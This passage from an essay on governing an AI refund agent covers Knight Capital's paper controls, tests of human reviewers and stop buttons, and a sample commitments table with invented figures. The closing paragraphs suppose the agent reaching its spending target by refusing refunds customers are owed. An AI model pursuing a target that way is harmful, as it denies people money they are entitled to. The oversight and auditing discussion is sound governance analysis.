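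The documents were much weaker than a reader would expect from the signatures. Knight's first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Staff disagreed over whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that controls existed. The written description omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data. After that loss, Knight fixed the specific fault but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

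Even the chief executive's certificate was defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. He didn't notice the difference. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Correcting it would not have stopped the orders on 1 August. Similar wording would have suited the certification under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, in which chief executives certify that they have processes in place.

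Documents can still help. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the incident, and the gaps in Knight's paperwork gave investigators specific failings to hold against the company. A signed document is evidence of what somebody undertook to do, so others can test whether it happens, though the sceptic is right that it isn't evidence of control.

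The retailer could easily run such tests, for example by submitting a claim for $151 to see whether an employee receives it, or by pressing the stop button on a quiet morning and timing how long the refusals take to stop. FINRA's guidance on market access similarly describes periodic tests of a firm's controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

Reviewers need testing too. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action, and how long they take. Very few changes and very short times may mean that reviewers are approving whatever they see. Neither figure is conclusive, because a good agent rarely needs correcting, and an experienced reviewer may recognise a routine claim at a glance. Reviewers are much more likely to be approving claims without checking them properly if they spend ten seconds on claims that need three minutes and also miss faulty ones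 that the manager has planted.

A company could also fake the reasons in its records, perhaps by having a language model write them just before an audit. To check, an auditor could ask the manager to explain, without her notes, why the cap is $150 rather than $300 and what she would need to see before changing it. If she made the decision, she should be able to give some explanation, even if she has forgotten the figures.

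### A record for the refund agent

The retailer's record could be short. The names and figures below are invented.

| Commitment | Author | Reason | Next review | Who may demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut refund spending by 10% by catching dishonest claims and duplicate payments | Karl Adler, operations director | An audit put dishonest claims at 5% of spending and duplicates at 8% | 31 March 2027 | The board; customers whose claims the agent refused |
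| Never refuse a refund that the law requires | Ruth Stein, head of legal | The retailer owes these refunds whatever they cost | 30 June 2027, or when the law changes | Customers, courts, consumer regulators |
| Let refusals go out unread unless the description is ambiguous | Karl Adler | Reading 300 a day would take 15 hours; Joan Pike reads 50 a week instead | 31 January 2027, or after three wrongful refusals in one sample | Refused customers; the board |
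| Pay up to $150 unread if the claim matches an order, and at most $60,000 a day in total | Joan Pike, refunds manager | Reading every claim would take 100 hours a day; such payments have never exceeded $52,000 in a day | 31 January 2027 | Karl Adler; auditors |
| Pass claims with a fraud score above 70 to an employee | Joan Pike | This delays 38 honest customers a day; a threshold of 40 would delay 190 | 31 January 2027 | Delayed customers; Karl Adler |
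| Stop all refusals if their share rises by a quarter within a week | Joan Pike; the employee on duty presses the button | A sudden rise is more likely to be a fault than a wave of dishonest customers | 31 March 2027, and after every stop | Refused customers; Karl Adler |

The retailer originally made the third entry without noticing. If nobody is willing to sign it, employees should read the refusals.

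The record also has to be kept up to date when staff change. When Adler leaves, his successor should confirm or change each of his entries within a month and sign the result. Otherwise, soon nobody will remember choosing the 10% figure.

Writing the reasons side by side also shows that Adler's target and Pike's fraud threshold are barely compatible. At a threshold of 70, employees see only half of the dishonest claims. If they catch every one they see, and these claims are of ordinary size, that saves 2.5% of spending. The other 7.5% has to come from duplicates, so the agent would need to catch about 94% of them. At a threshold of 40, employees see four-fifths of the dishonest claims, and catching three-quarters of the duplicates would be enough, but 152 more honest customers would wait every day.

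Adler could lower the target, or Pike could lower the threshold. If they do neither and the agent misses some duplicates, it can reach 10% only by turning away people who are owed money. Both of them will then have to explain why they made neither change.
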